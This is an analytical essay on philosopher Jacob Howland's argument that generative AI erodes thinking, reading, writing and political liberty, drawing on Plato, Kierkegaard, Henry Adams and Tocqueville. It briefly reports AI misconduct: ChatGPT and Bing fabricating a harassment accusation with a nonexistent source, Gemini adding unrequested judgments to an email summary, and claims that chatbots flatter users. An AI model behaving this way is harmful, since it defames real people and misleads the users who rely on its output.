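# Jacob Howland's argument that generative AI erodes thinking, reading and writing

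## Who is Jacob Howland, and what has he said about AI?

Jacob Howland is an American philosopher who has worked mostly on Plato and the nineteenth-century Danish thinker Søren Kierkegaard. Since April 2023 he has also written and spoken about generative AI, which is software trained on very many examples to produce text, images or other content on request. He thinks that people who hand their reading, writing and thinking over to such software will get worse at all three, and may also give up some of their freedom. Experiments can at least partly test his prediction about skills, but his claim about freedom is political, and he bases it much more on the old books he knows best.

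Howland is McFarlin Professor of Philosophy Emeritus at the University of Tulsa. The biography accompanying *Philosophy and the Mirror of Technology*, his 2022 interview with the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists five books. *The Republic: The Odyssey of Philosophy* (1993) and *Glaucon's Fate* (2018) are about the *Republic*, Plato's dialogue on justice. The others are *The Paradox of Political Philosophy* (1998), on the trial of Socrates, *Kierkegaard and Socrates* (2006) and *Plato and the Talmud* (2011). He also studies how writers and philosophers responded to the Holocaust and to Soviet totalitarianism, which helps explain why he often mentions commissars when he talks about technology.

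He later became provost (chief academic officer) of the University of Austin, a new private university in Texas, and dean of its Intellectual Foundations Program. UnHerd's *Jacob Howland*, his author profile at the British online magazine that ran his AI essays, still lists both titles but is out of date. The Free Press' *Jacob Howland*, his profile at an American news site that published him in May 2026, lists him as a former provost. He held the post in 2023, when he made his main statements about AI, so he was speaking as a university leader.

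### The 2022 interview on Socrates and Kierkegaard

Charlie Taben, who edits a series on philosophy and technology for the association's blog, interviewed Howland about *Kierkegaard and Socrates*. They discussed the idea that nobody can simply give another person a truth to live by, which may underlie Howland's later worry about AI.

The book is a study of *Philosophical Fragments*, which Kierkegaard published under the name Johannes Climacus. Climacus assumes that there is a truth people need in order to live well and that they can know it, and he asks how they come to know it. In the Socratic view, the truth already lies within the learner, who recollects it through inquiry, and a teacher only provides the occasion. Christianity holds that the learner has lost the condition for understanding the truth through sin, and that only God can restore that condition, which he does by entering history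 as a particular man. Howland told Taben that philosophy and faith, put this way, repel each other like magnets, but he then spent much of the interview on what they have in common.

They both see this kind of truth as different from arithmetic, where two plus two makes four whoever does the sum. As Howland explained Climacus, an ethical or religious truth is true in the sense that matters only if the person who holds it tries to live up to it. Howland's example was "Live not by lies", the slogan of the Russian dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, which he said becomes ethically false when a Soviet commissar says it.

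The same is true of justice. Someone with a complete account of what justice is would still have to *be* just, which for Howland takes continual judgments about how to act as circumstances change. Judgment in this sense is the ability to decide what is true, important or right in a particular case when no rule settles it. Howland called this work Sisyphean, because the Socratic philosopher never finishes the climb towards understanding and never quite knows how to apply what he has understood when he comes back down.

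Kierkegaard aimed this at the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel and his followers. According to Howland, they wanted to understand the truth from an absolute standpoint and forgot that they were particular people living at a particular time. Climacus compares such a thinker to a dancer who can leap higher than anyone else and wants the audience to believe he can fly.

Howland did not connect this to AI himself. When Taben mentioned "quantum artificial intelligence" in his last question, Howland replied about physics and religious faith and did not address AI. One could still interpret his account as applying to chatbots. A chatbot can produce a correct paragraph about justice in seconds, but on his account the paragraph does nothing for a reader who never tries to live by it.

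The reading also has weaknesses. In the religious half of the account, the learner does receive something, because God restores the condition for understanding, though the learner must still accept it in a decision of faith. The argument also covers only ethical and religious truth, so it gives no reason to worry about someone who asks a machine for a train time or the proof of a theorem. It therefore cannot on its own support the claim that AI weakens thinking in general. That claim needs a different argument, about effort and practice, which Howland began to make the following year.

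### His statements on AI since 2023

"AI is a false prophet" came out in UnHerd on 15 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was a large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on an enormous quantity of text to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. Users could type a request in ordinary language and get back an essay, a summary, a translation or working computer code. OpenAI advertised that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. It also made up facts and references, in prose as confident as the rest of its output.

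Those systems are now several generations old, and far more people use their successors, so the habit Howland warned about has become common. Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025) that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

In an early passage of the essay, which RealClearBooks' *AI Is a False Prophet* (2023) reproduces, Howland lists causes for alarm about AI. He mentions the bar exam, lawyers afraid for their jobs, medical professionals' concern about fabricated research papers, and several cases of libel involving ChatGPT. His political worry already appears in this first essay, where he ends the list by writing that the US Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation were spending public money on AI tools for censorship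 and for automating state propaganda.

Two more UnHerd essays came out that summer: "Welcome to Fahrenheit 2023" on 26 June and "AI has always plagued mankind" on 17 July.

Also on 26 June, Howland appeared on an 82-minute episode of EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's interview podcast. According to the episode summary, *Jacob Howland on the Hidden Human Costs of AI* (2023), they discussed how technology can lead to intellectual atrophy, the loss of a mental ability through lack of use. They also discussed AI in education and its possible effects on curiosity. Howland's biggest concern, according to the summary, was that people who outsource their tasks and thinking to machines will surrender their liberty.

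Howland states his views much more fully in The Symbolic World's *Technological Cannibalism*, a 68-minute video conversation with the podcaster Jonathan Pageau. In October 2023, Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* recommended the video as considerably clearer than most of what people were saying about AI. Howland argues in it that every technological advance subtracts something from people's own capabilities, and that reading and writing skills have begun to deteriorate as students and professors hand these tasks to ChatGPT. He was thinking aloud with a sympathetic host, and some of what he said is looser than one would expect from him in print.

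The cannibalism of the title, for instance, is Pageau's idea. Pageau predicted that ChatGPT would deteriorate once its developers trained it on an internet full of its own output. Howland agreed and said he took some solace from the thought. He described the chatbot as gathering mostly unintelligent material from the internet and making connections within it, with no way to tell true from false. A professor had told him about a student paper on *Romeo and Juliet* in which Juliet catches a cab. His description of a large language model is rough, and this part of his case is the most likely to date, because a complaint about one chatbot's blunders no longer applies once a better chatbot arrives. If anything, a better chatbot makes his worry about rust more pressing, since people then have more reason to hand over the work.

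In both interviews, Howland drew on the American historian Henry Adams, born in 1838, to describe the pace of change. Adams grew up in a Boston that believed it had, as Howland quoted him, "solved the universe". By 1900 he was living with telephones and electric light, and scientists had learned that atoms decay. Adams used two symbols for this change. The Virgin stood for biblical religion, which had directed people's energies through love and produced cathedrals, music and crusades. The dynamo, the big electrical generator he had seen at world's fairs, stood for a power that promises salvation in this life and never stops changing. Howland told Pageau that people become what they pay attention to, and that in Adams's lifetime they had turned from the Virgin to the dynamo.

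Adams also calculated from coal production figures since 1800 that the power available to human beings was doubling every ten years. He feared that at some point the mind might break up like a meteor entering the atmosphere. Howland extended the trend to computing, saying that computer chips had doubled in capacity every year or two since 1970 and that the progress of AI was "literally unmeasurable" because nobody understands how the systems work inside.

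That last step does not follow, because researchers can measure what a system does without knowing how it works. The bar exam result Howland had cited in April was such a measurement. He also suggested that a rapid rise in mental illness showed the crack-up had already begun, but he offered no study connecting the two.

Leisure worried him as well. He cited the economist John Maynard Keynes's forecast, made in the early 1930s, that within a century people would no longer need to work and would face the problem of what to do with themselves. Howland complained that schools do not educate anyone for that. He thought people with free time were much more likely to turn to sex robots than to learn languages and take up painting, as promoters of AI imagine. He also did not think that escaping a disliked job would be the blessing people suppose. He gave the example of lottery winners, who quit their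 jobs, move house and find that the basic structure of their lives has gone.

Howland told Pageau that he was not against technology, and that opposing it would make no difference because it is here to stay. He wanted people to use it under the guidance of a moral or spiritual standard that they had not made themselves, though he added that he was not making a religious statement. He also wanted schools to keep teaching in classrooms with living teachers.

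Howland's later essays that might seem to continue the argument do not discuss generative AI. On 7 February 2024, Howland (2024) published "We are all prisoners in Plato's Cave" in UnHerd. The essay takes its image from the *Republic*, where chained prisoners watch shadows on a wall and believe they are seeing the whole of reality. Howland argues that ideology and social media have split Americans into many small caves, each with its own shadows, and that genuine education, which happens face to face, is the way out. He discusses the algorithms that choose which stories and images people see, but not software that writes.

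*The extinction of the political animal* (Howland, 2024) followed on 17 April and does not mention AI. Howland argues that public debate is dying because people give up their individual judgment to belong to a camp. He blames social media, growing state control and, underlying both, a very old human wish not to be shunned. He writes that technology "merely amplifies a disease to which all democratic republics are prone".

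Howland's emphasis had shifted, though his underlying idea had changed little. In 2023 he argued that reading and writing were rusting in disuse because a machine had taken over the work. By April 2024 he was writing that citizens' "political muscles" had atrophied from disuse, and he blamed conformity and an overprotective state. If anything, the 2024 essays complicate his earlier arguments against AI rather than add to them, because a technology that only amplifies an old problem cannot be its main cause.

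UnHerd lists twenty essays by Howland between November 2021 and January 2025. Only two have AI in the title, both from 2023. The list doesn't cover all his journalism, since he has also written for City Journal, Commentary, the New Criterion and several other magazines. On 1 May 2026 he returned to the Cave in The Free Press, with "Plato's Cave and the Rise of the Highly Educated Radical". The summary under the headline is about professors who teach students to see identity groups where there are individuals.

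## How does Howland think AI weakens thinking, reading and writing?

Howland has not set out his argument about lost skills step by step. Most of it is in one paragraph of "AI is a false prophet", where Howland (2023) replies to a 2018 *Scientific American* article that had predicted advanced AI would "augment our abilities". He calls the prediction Pollyannaish, because people lose what they stop using. With some help from the rest of the essay, the argument goes roughly like this:

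1. People's abilities weaken when they stop using them. Howland states this outright: "all human capacities tend to atrophy in disuse".
2. Reading and writing exercise the ability to think. He assumes this. He goes straight from AI "changing the way we think (or don't)" to students' homework, as if homework were plainly a kind of thinking.
3. A chatbot removes the need to do one's own reading and writing. His example is students who have ChatGPT do their homework, for professors who perhaps have it write their lectures.
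4. Most people will take the easier way. He only hints at this, by calling such students and professors "intellectually lazy".
5. So people will get worse at thinking, reading and writing. He imagines a time when people have "lost the habit of thinking for ourselves", and he told Pageau that reading and writing had already begun to decline.

Psychologists call the behaviour in the third step cognitive offloading: using an outside aid, such as a notebook or a chatbot, to do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. Everyone does this to some extent, so the argument depends on what kind of work people hand over and what they do instead.

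### Disuse and leisure

The first premise is true of many skills, such as playing the piano, but "all" is probably too strong, since an adult who has read for forty years will not forget how. "Atrophy" is also the wrong word for a student who has never built an argument, because that student has no such ability to lose. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, describe this case better when they worry about students' cognitive development, which they consider a deeper concern than plagiarism or misinformation. Never developing an ability may also be worse than losing it, because someone out of practice can start practising again, while someone who never learned may not know that anything is missing.

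Defenders of AI often compare it to a calculator. In an essay on AI and judgment at the economics site Econlib, a writer who happily uses generative AI for recipes, lecture outlines and code accepts the comparison as more or less true but isn't reassured by it. Calculators and related software have relieved people of much of the work of thinking about quantities, so the comparison supports Howland's first premise. But few adults miss long division, which shows that people can lose a skill and be content with the trade, so Howland needs a reason to think that reading and writing are different.

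He also needs to show that people will not replace the lost exercise with something just as demanding. A person who no longer does sums by hand might take up harder mathematics. Howland's doubts about leisure are relevant here, though he doesn't present them as part of the argument. In "AI is a false prophet" he quotes Keynes's answer to people who looked forward to doing nothing but listening to songs. Keynes said life would be tolerable only for those who did the singing, "and how few of us can sing!" Two months later, on EconTalk, Howland similarly argued that too much leisure is at best a mixed blessing.

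Howland overstates Keynes's forecast when he says Keynes predicted that machines would make labour obsolete. According to Jewish World Review, Keynes expected people to meet their material needs by working 15 hours a week, and to face the problem of living "wisely and agreeably and well" in the rest of their time. Howland also has thin evidence that they would fail. He relies on Keynes's low opinion of how the rich of his day behaved, which has little bearing on a student who saves an evening on an essay and spends it at a paid job or on another course.

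### Is writing a kind of thinking?

Howland divides intelligence into discursive thinking, which is the analysis and synthesis of information through symbols such as words and numbers, and intuition, which is a direct grasp of reality. His example of intuition is sensing whether the people closest to us deserve trust. He says AI simulates only discursive thinking. But if a chatbot can take over only that part, its users keep their intuition and may even have more time to use it, a difficulty Howland does not address.

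Howland could reply that the two parts work together. He writes that human intelligence, unlike AI, can compare symbols with the things they represent. Readers make this comparison all the time, for example when they read a definition of courage and think of a brave person they know whom it doesn't fit. If a chatbot does the reading, it takes over only the words, but people who never read the definition have no occasion to make the comparison.

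Howland's UnHerd essay "Welcome to Fahrenheit 2023" opens with censorship rather than AI, but soon turns to what language does for people. He writes that the soul takes in impressions and assembles them into "a more or less meaningful whole". People have to sort "social and psychological chaos" using *logos*, a Greek word he explains as reason, speech, order and proportion. If he is right, finding words for an experience is part of understanding it, and people who get the words from elsewhere understand less.

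None of this shows that thinking requires writing, and "writing is thinking" is false as a general statement. Socrates, the philosopher Howland most admires, wrote no philosophy and did his thinking in conversation. People also think while they walk or repair an engine, and plenty of writing, such as a routine cover letter, takes hardly any thought.

Howland needs only the weaker claim that writing makes people think through things they otherwise would not. That seems right for most students. A vague point can go unnoticed in conversation, but in an essay the student has to say which claim supports which, and can reread it the next day and find that one doesn't support the other. A student might lose nothing by arguing with a good teacher for an hour instead of writing the essay, but a student who uses a chatbot's essay instead misses both the writing and the argument.

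### A student and the first book of the *Republic*

Suppose a professor assigns Book I of Plato's *Republic* and an essay on whether Socrates refutes Thrasymachus. Socrates asks several people what justice is. Cephalus, a rich old man, suggests that it is telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether one should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. Thrasymachus then says that justice is the advantage of the stronger, because rulers make laws to benefit themselves. Socrates answers that a doctor, as a doctor, looks after the patient's good, and that a ruler does the same for his subjects. Thrasymachus replies that shepherds don't fatten sheep for the good of the sheep. Socrates keeps arguing until Thrasymachus turns sullen, and then admits that he still does not know what justice is.

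A chatbot's summary will probably get all of this right. But a student who asks for one will not have found Cephalus's answer sensible and then seen it fail, or had to think of cases to test the next definition. Someone reading the dialogue may also notice that Thrasymachus has stopped giving real answers by the end, and may suspect that Socrates has silenced him without persuading him, which would be a good subject for an essay. A summary might well mention this, but the student would then be learning it as a fact about the *Republic*. Kierkegaard, as Howland reads him, thought that kind of second-hand truth worth little in ethics.

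A student who reads the book but asks AI for an outline keeps the benefits of reading it but hands over most of the decisions about what is important. The outline determines whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the shepherds are central or a side issue. The student still has to do the work of explaining each step in sentences.

A student who starts from a chatbot's draft may still make those decisions but no longer test them by writing the argument out. Many people believe they have an argument until they try to write it down. The student might never discover that the comparison with doctors works only if ruling is a skill like medicine. First Things' *Automating the Human Mind* describes an assignment in which ChatGPT produces the outline and first draft, and the student edits and checks the facts. A professor at a top university called this assignment typical. Editing is demanding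 for someone who already knows the book and can write, and a beginner has much less knowledge and skill to judge the draft by.

Students lose the least when a chatbot criticizes a finished draft. They have already done the reading, planning and writing, and the chatbot points out, for example, that the third paragraph assumes what it should prove. They lose some practice at finding their own mistakes, and more if they also ask the chatbot to fix the paragraph. Otherwise the exchange is fairly close to what Socrates does for the people he questions. First Things also complains about an assignment in which students write something of their own and then check it against ChatGPT's version. Howland's premises give much less reason to object to this assignment, since students do the writing before they see ChatGPT's version.

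Howland's argument is strong against using AI for summaries and drafts, weaker against using it for outlines, and weakest against using it for criticism. "AI is a false prophet" does not draw these distinctions, and its only classroom example is students who use ChatGPT to do their homework.

### Do people take the easier way?

Howland offers no figures for his fourth premise, but at least one teacher has described it happening. Sarofian-Butin (2024) reports in *I thought I could harness AI for the good* that he encouraged his students to use ChatGPT for help with the hard parts of his course, and they let it do all their thinking for them. One student used it even though, as they wrote in an anonymous survey, it felt as if it could be cheating because "we aren't really using our own knowledge". This is one teacher's experience, so it shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

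People do not always avoid effort. They still run although they own cars, and they still play chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Runners and chess players chose the activity and would gain nothing by skipping it, but students often did not choose the essay and get a grade for the finished product whoever wrote it. The fourth premise may therefore be truer of homework than of people in general, and universities could change the homework. First Things mentions a few professors who have returned to oral examinations and to essays written in class without computers.

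How much people read before AI also matters. In "Welcome to Fahrenheit 2023" Howland calls avid readers "a small and dwindling minority", and several UnHerd subscribers disputed this in the comments. One replied that deep readers had always been uncommon. Another pointed out that annual sales of printed books in the United States had risen from 330 to 404 million since 2018, and a third answered that sales figures don't show who is reading. The first objection seems the best. If most adults never read demanding books, AI cannot take the habit from them. But it can still affect the years when a school or university makes them try, which for many people may be the only years they do.

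Those readers were arguing with Howland about books and censorship. No critic appears to have published a reply that names him and addresses his argument about AI and lost skills, so objections to it have to come from the wider debate.

The economist Tyler Cowen is one of the more optimistic people in that debate. In an EconTalk episode recorded in February (2026), he told Roberts that college classes should spend significant time teaching students how to use AI, and that he was not worried about its effects on the future workplace. There is a good case for such teaching, since students will use chatbots whatever their professors say, and those who learn to question the output will be better off than those who copy it. Cowen's supporters could even cite Sarofian-Butin's class as evidence, arguing that encouraging students to use a tool is different from teaching them to use it well.

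The best reply on Howland's behalf is that students need to learn to read well before they can judge a chatbot's answers. A student has to be able to read Thrasymachus to tell whether a chatbot has him right, and practice at giving a chatbot instructions does not teach that. This reply is compatible with AI classes for students who already read and write well, but it counts against replacing reading and writing with those classes. Roberts and Cowen also discussed whether a college education has value if it aims to help students become the people they want to be rather than to master a subject. Howland sees the first aim as most of the reason to go to college.

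### Plato's complaint about writing

Plato made a similar complaint about writing itself in the *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory. The Greek word for what he offers, *pharmakon*, can mean either a remedy or a poison (Alexander and Lichtenberg, 2026), and Thamus thinks writing is a poison. He predicts that people who trust in it will stop practising their memory and become forgetful, which is Howland's first premise applied to memory. He also predicts that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little, with "the show of wisdom without the reality" (translation quoted in Human Element's *The Semblance of Truth*, 2026).

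The usual answer is that history proved Socrates wrong. As jamesrahenry puts it in *The Technology That Will Make Us Forget (Again)*, the new technology did not bring the catastrophe its critics expected. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) offers a better version, granting that Plato was partly right about memory but arguing that few people would say writing did more harm than good, not least because Plato's dialogues survive only in writing. On this view, every such technology does some harm, and people have to ask whether the benefits outweigh it. Howland seems to half agree. In the 2026 podcast *Potent Stuff, A Conversation with Prof. Jacob Howland*, he said of technology in general that "we exchange one kind of fatality for another".

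Marinaccio (2026) thinks Thamus's warning was premature for writing but that the widespread embrace of AI "thoroughly vindicates" it. This view has some merit. A scroll stores words someone has already composed, and its reader still has to work out what they mean. Writing relieved people's memories and gave them more to reason about, whereas a chatbot can also do much of the reasoning. The difference is partly one of degree, since students could always buy a study guide or pay someone to write an essay. But those options cost money and took some arranging, while a chatbot can do the same work for almost any text in seconds.

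In another respect, chatbots do better than books by Socrates's own standard. A little later in the *Phaedrus*, he complains that written words cannot answer questions and only repeat the same thing for ever. A student can ask a chatbot why Socrates brings up doctors, object to the answer and get a new one. Howland would not count this as conversation. He writes in "AI is a false prophet" that today's idols talk back, but only in "the ventriloquised voice of human beings", and that AI has no point of view of its own. That may be a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a wise friend, but it does not show that a student who argues with one gets no mental exercise.

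Howland's ancient parallel in that essay is the Golden Calf, the idol that the Israelites made from their own earrings and then worshipped. He uses it mainly in his argument about liberty, and he does not mention the *Phaedrus*. The title of "AI has always plagued mankind" also presents the trouble as an old one.

### What Howland would do about it

Howland's remedy is liberal education, which aims to form free and thoughtful people, largely through reading and discussing demanding books, rather than train them for jobs. As dean at the University of Austin, he ran the Intellectual Foundations program, which takes up the first two years of an undergraduate degree. He says in his profile on the university's website that he wants graduates to be "exemplary selves in the Socratic sense", meaning active, reflective and confident people who are responsible citizens.

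By the 2026 podcast, Howland had left the university, and he sounded less sure that institutions were managing it. The host brought up Henry Adams's remark that Harvard College taught little, and taught it badly, but left the mind "open, supple, and ready to receive knowledge". Howland asked how many universities could claim as much today. He said that people were suffering from "a crisis of meaning" and that anything that gave them more meaning would help, ideally something done with others.

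Small classes that argue about a book fit Howland's diagnosis well, because if people lose abilities through disuse, they need somewhere to use them. But these classes are expensive, and most students will never attend a university that devotes two years to them. A student writing an essay on Thrasymachus at an ordinary university still has no guidance on which of a chatbot's offers of help to turn down.

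## Why does Howland see a threat to judgment and liberty?

Howland worries more about a country where most people habitually let chatbots write for them than about one student who does so for an essay on Thrasymachus. That student loses some practice, and nobody else is much affected. On EconTalk he warned of a surrender of liberty, and the people of such a country would give theirs up without anyone having to seize it.

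Howland relies on three claims without separating them: that people who do not practise judgment lose it, that people without judgment defer to machines, and that whoever controls the machines then governs those people. Any of these could be true without the others. Someone with excellent judgment may defer to a chatbot to save time, while someone with terrible judgment may ignore all advice. People could also enslave themselves to a machine that nobody controlled, which is closer to what Howland feared in 2023.

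### The argument of "AI is a false prophet"

Howland argues that AI is an idol, something people make and then serve. He derives "idolatry" from the Greek words for an insubstantial image and for servitude. In Exodus, God forbids idols to a people he has just freed from Pharaoh, and Howland reads this as a warning against becoming slaves again, this time to something they made. The Israelites make the Golden Calf anyway, credit it with bringing them out of Egypt, and start feasting the next day. Howland thinks they are really worshipping their own collective power, because a god they made themselves will not forbid them anything.

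Howland thinks AI fits the pattern because people built it out of their own words and now listen to it as if it knew better. He says that when AI is asked an ethical or political question, it can only decline to answer or work out the most likely opinion from what others have written, so a just answer would be a matter of luck. He also thought ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard showed an obvious left-wing slant when asked about Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

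Howland then asks what will happen if programmers remove the limits on AI out of ambition or fear for their jobs, or if people who no longer think for themselves give it authority over matters it cannot handle. He imagines a "Justice App" that instantly settles questions of distribution and punishment and that users treat as an oracle. He thought people would soon rely on AI in this way, since it was already standing in for clergy at some religious ceremonies and Catholics could use a confession chatbot.

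The essay ends with Moses ordering the Levites to kill the idolaters, and Howland asks whether people should expect "a similarly bloody consummation" when they treat AI as the word of God. This is the weakest part of the analogy, because in Exodus the true prophet orders the killing. The story shows idolaters being punished, not what happens to people who obey an idol. A commenter raised a related problem by asking how anyone today could tell a false prophet from a true one. Howland wants people to follow a moral standard they did not make, but they would need judgment to choose it.

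### How well do his examples hold up?

Howland repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but that figure was too high. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later pointed out that the comparison relied on people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and at about the 42nd on the essays. The correction matters less now that much better models exist. The example is also about lawyers' jobs and has little to do with liberty.

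The libels were real in the ordinary sense, whether or not a court would have found them libelous. Columbia Journalism Review describes how a lawyer asked ChatGPT for a list of academics accused of sexual harassment. ChatGPT named Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article that does not exist. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, then repeated the accusation and cited an opinion piece in which Turley had written about ChatGPT's false claim. This is good evidence that chatbots of the time were unreliable. It also shows why people need to check sources themselves, since anyone who opened Turley's piece would have seen the mistake.

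Only the third example, about state-funded censorship and propaganda, bears directly on liberty. Howland quotes its most alarming phrases without naming the programmes or the person he is quoting. The National Science Foundation did pay for research on software to spot misinformation, and Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made much the same accusation in a 2024 report. But such software becomes a tool of censorship only when someone uses it to suppress lawful speech, and Howland does not show that anyone has done so.

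### Henry Adams and the speed of change

Henry Adams feared that power was growing too fast for the human mind. Howland applies this fear to AI, which gives him a reason to think the danger is urgent. Adams also provides a link to idolatry, writing in his autobiography that the great dynamos at the Paris exhibition of 1900 came to feel like a moral force and that one began to pray to them.

Howland does not spell out how speed threatens liberty, but the connection is probably that citizens need time to see what a technology does, argue about it and pass laws. On this reading, if a new version arrives before they finish arguing about the old one, the companies that make it decide how everyone will live with it.

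That worry is reasonable, but Adams's century is poor evidence for it. Americans lived through the arrival of the telephone, the airplane and the computer, and far more of them could vote at the end of the twentieth century than at the start. Progress has also not always seemed to be accelerating. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says there was a serious debate before COVID and AI about whether what it calls the "Adams curve" was flattening.

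### Who would be in charge?

Some of Howland's readers disagreed about whether anyone controls AI. One commenter under "AI is a false prophet" thought much of its purpose was to concentrate wealth and power among 1% of the population. Another replied that this confused purpose with effect, and asked whether it would be scarier if no one was in charge.

Howland's 2023 essay is closer to the second reader's view, since nobody forces the Israelites to worship the calf. In his 2024 essay on Plato's Cave, he writes much more about rulers. Hidden puppeteers cast the shadows, and they need the consent of prisoners who don't understand what they are consenting to. But he says that in today's cave the line between prisoners and puppeteers is blurred.

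Two months later, Howland turned in an essay to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville feared a gentle despotism that would look after its citizens, keep them in permanent childhood and perhaps spare them "the trouble of thinking". A chatbot can spare people that trouble, though Howland does not say so there. One UnHerd reader of the essay feared that technology makes surveillance and censorship much easier, which could happen even to citizens with sound judgment.

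UnHerd published Howland's essay "How misology stole our humanity" on 5 June 2026. Misology is hatred of *logos*, or reasoned speech. Howland argues that as AI learns more about each person, it will be able to influence them with countless individual nudges, in directions that "it (or its hidden masters)" prefer. He fears this may permanently damage people's ability to think, speak and act independently.

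Howland's evidence is a summary of an email chain, which Google's Gemini wrote for him in Gmail. According to the summary, one person had "incorrectly claimed Trump opened Straits" and another had used an offensive term for head coverings. Howland says Google designs such nudges to eliminate "wrongthink". The example shows that Gemini added judgments to private emails it was supposed only to shorten, but it doesn't establish what Google intended, and Howland could still read the emails and disagree.

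He also complains that companies build chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. This is hard to reconcile with the Gemini example, where the software corrected people. Flattery and correction could work together if flattery made people trust a chatbot that later steered them, but he gives no example of this. His 2023 remark that nobody fully understands how advanced AI works raises another difficulty. People who do not fully understand a system cannot control it very precisely, though they can still do so crudely, for instance by telling it to avoid a subject.

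### McCord and Trout on freedom

Cosmos Institute's *Will AI Enhance Human Freedom and Happiness?* is a debate between Brendan McCord, the institute's founder, and Bernhardt Trout, a professor of chemical engineering at MIT. Neither mentions Howland, but Trout's position is very close to his. Trout argues that as people let AI do more for them, they give up their freedoms and the ability to use their minds, and that an elite will write its own unexamined opinions into the algorithms. He asks the audience to imagine a few bots replacing four million teachers, who in his view already think too much alike.

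McCord thinks AI could make people freer if its developers modeled it on markets as well as on the human mind. In a market, millions of strangers adjust their plans to one another through prices, without needing anyone to direct them. He would like AI to help buyers and sellers find each other in the same way, without a company prying into anyone's private thoughts. A central supercomputer that made the decisions would be rigid and leave people dependent on it.

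McCord and Trout agree on more than the format suggests. McCord also cites Tocqueville's gentle despotism, accepts that people's higher abilities would atrophy without independent use, and recommends liberal education. They disagree mainly about whether AI has to concentrate power. Most people now use chatbots from a handful of large companies, which supports Trout's view. But those companies compete, and people can download free models and run them on their own machines, so no single company controls all the answers.

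McCord also offers some evidence that habits of mind affect politics. He had met a researcher who compared how older people from East and West Berlin responded to official guidance during the pandemic, and found that those who grew up in the East were much more compliant. This fits Howland's idea that people can get used to obeying. But East Berliners had lived under a dictatorship with a secret police, which is very different from having a convenient assistant, and some of them may have judged the guidance sensible.

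### Why a chatbot is different from a doctor

People already rely on much that they cannot check. Patients take the tablets their doctor prescribes, and few people who look up a date in an encyclopedia then check it in the archives. This doesn't make them less free, and they would know much less if they insisted on working everything out themselves. So Howland needs to explain why deferring to a chatbot is worse.

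One difference between a chatbot and a human expert is the range of subjects it covers. A doctor has authority only on medicine, and even then the patient decides whether to have an operation. A chatbot will discuss a rash, a divorce and an election in one conversation. When a student in the audience pointed out that people had complained about new technologies since Roman times, Trout replied that AI is different because it presumes to cover everything.

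Encyclopedias also print the same entry for every reader, so critics can find a biased one. A chatbot's answers are private and can vary from person to person, which would make the individual nudges Howland describes hard to detect. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor with different training, but someone who asks a second chatbot may get much the same answer because its developers trained it on much the same text.

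In *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, Malik (2023) describes how police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man, for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The police had relied on a facial recognition match, which is not generative AI, but this is still a clear case of someone losing his liberty because others deferred to a machine. It does not follow Howland's sequence, though. The officers may have just failed to use their judgment, rather than lost it through disuse, and Reid himself had not deferred to anything. Malik objects to holding machines responsible for human decisions, and talk of AI enslaving people risks doing that.

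Deferring to a chatbot can be harmless. Asking one to convert a recipe is like using a reference book. The danger is greater when people ask it what they should want or whom to vote for, and greater still if they all ask the same chatbot. People have always taken political opinions from priests, parties and newspapers, but those authorities publicly disagreed with one another.

### What if the machine is right?

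Howland's 2023 description of AI's output as "artificial regurgitations" of material from shallow pools of digital content is out of date. So are Trout's claim that AI deals with the average or the mediocre and the view, held even by McCord, that the systems of the day could not reason well enough for scientific discovery. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model cannot have copied the result from the internet, because nobody had found it before.

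Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever produced it, but there is no similar way to check answers about justice or wisdom, which Howland said machines were not equipped to assess. People are now trying to build AI for such questions. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) presents a prototype, Pensatura, meant to supply "philosophy on demand" quickly enough to inform important decisions. It resembles Howland's Justice App but is more careful. It records each argument's premises, how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and the objections, so a user can find the step to dispute, though a decision-maker in a hurry might not read any of this.

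In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research and make the discipline capital-intensive, and he welcomes this. Even if he is right about the quality of that research, this change would give Howland a new reason to worry about control, because the best philosophical reasoning would belong to whoever could afford the machines.

Better machines might answer Howland's complaint that AI is unreliable, but they need not weaken his case for judging things oneself. One of his readers imagined a politician winning office by promising to do whatever a simulated Nelson Mandela advised, and another replied that politicians already seemed to fall short of GPT-4's policy recommendations. Even if the AI's advice were better, voters who could not assess it would not notice if it got worse or if the AI's owner changed it to suit himself. This is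 a practical reason to keep using one's own judgment, and it applies more strongly to a good machine than to a bad one because people check a good one less.

Howland also thinks that judging for oneself is part of being a free adult. Under the despotism Tocqueville described, the government works for people's happiness but wrongly insists on being the only judge of what that happiness is. In Howland's telling of the Cave, the freed prisoner begins to discover that he has judgment of his own because someone shows him the puppets and asks him what they are, rather than telling him the right answer.

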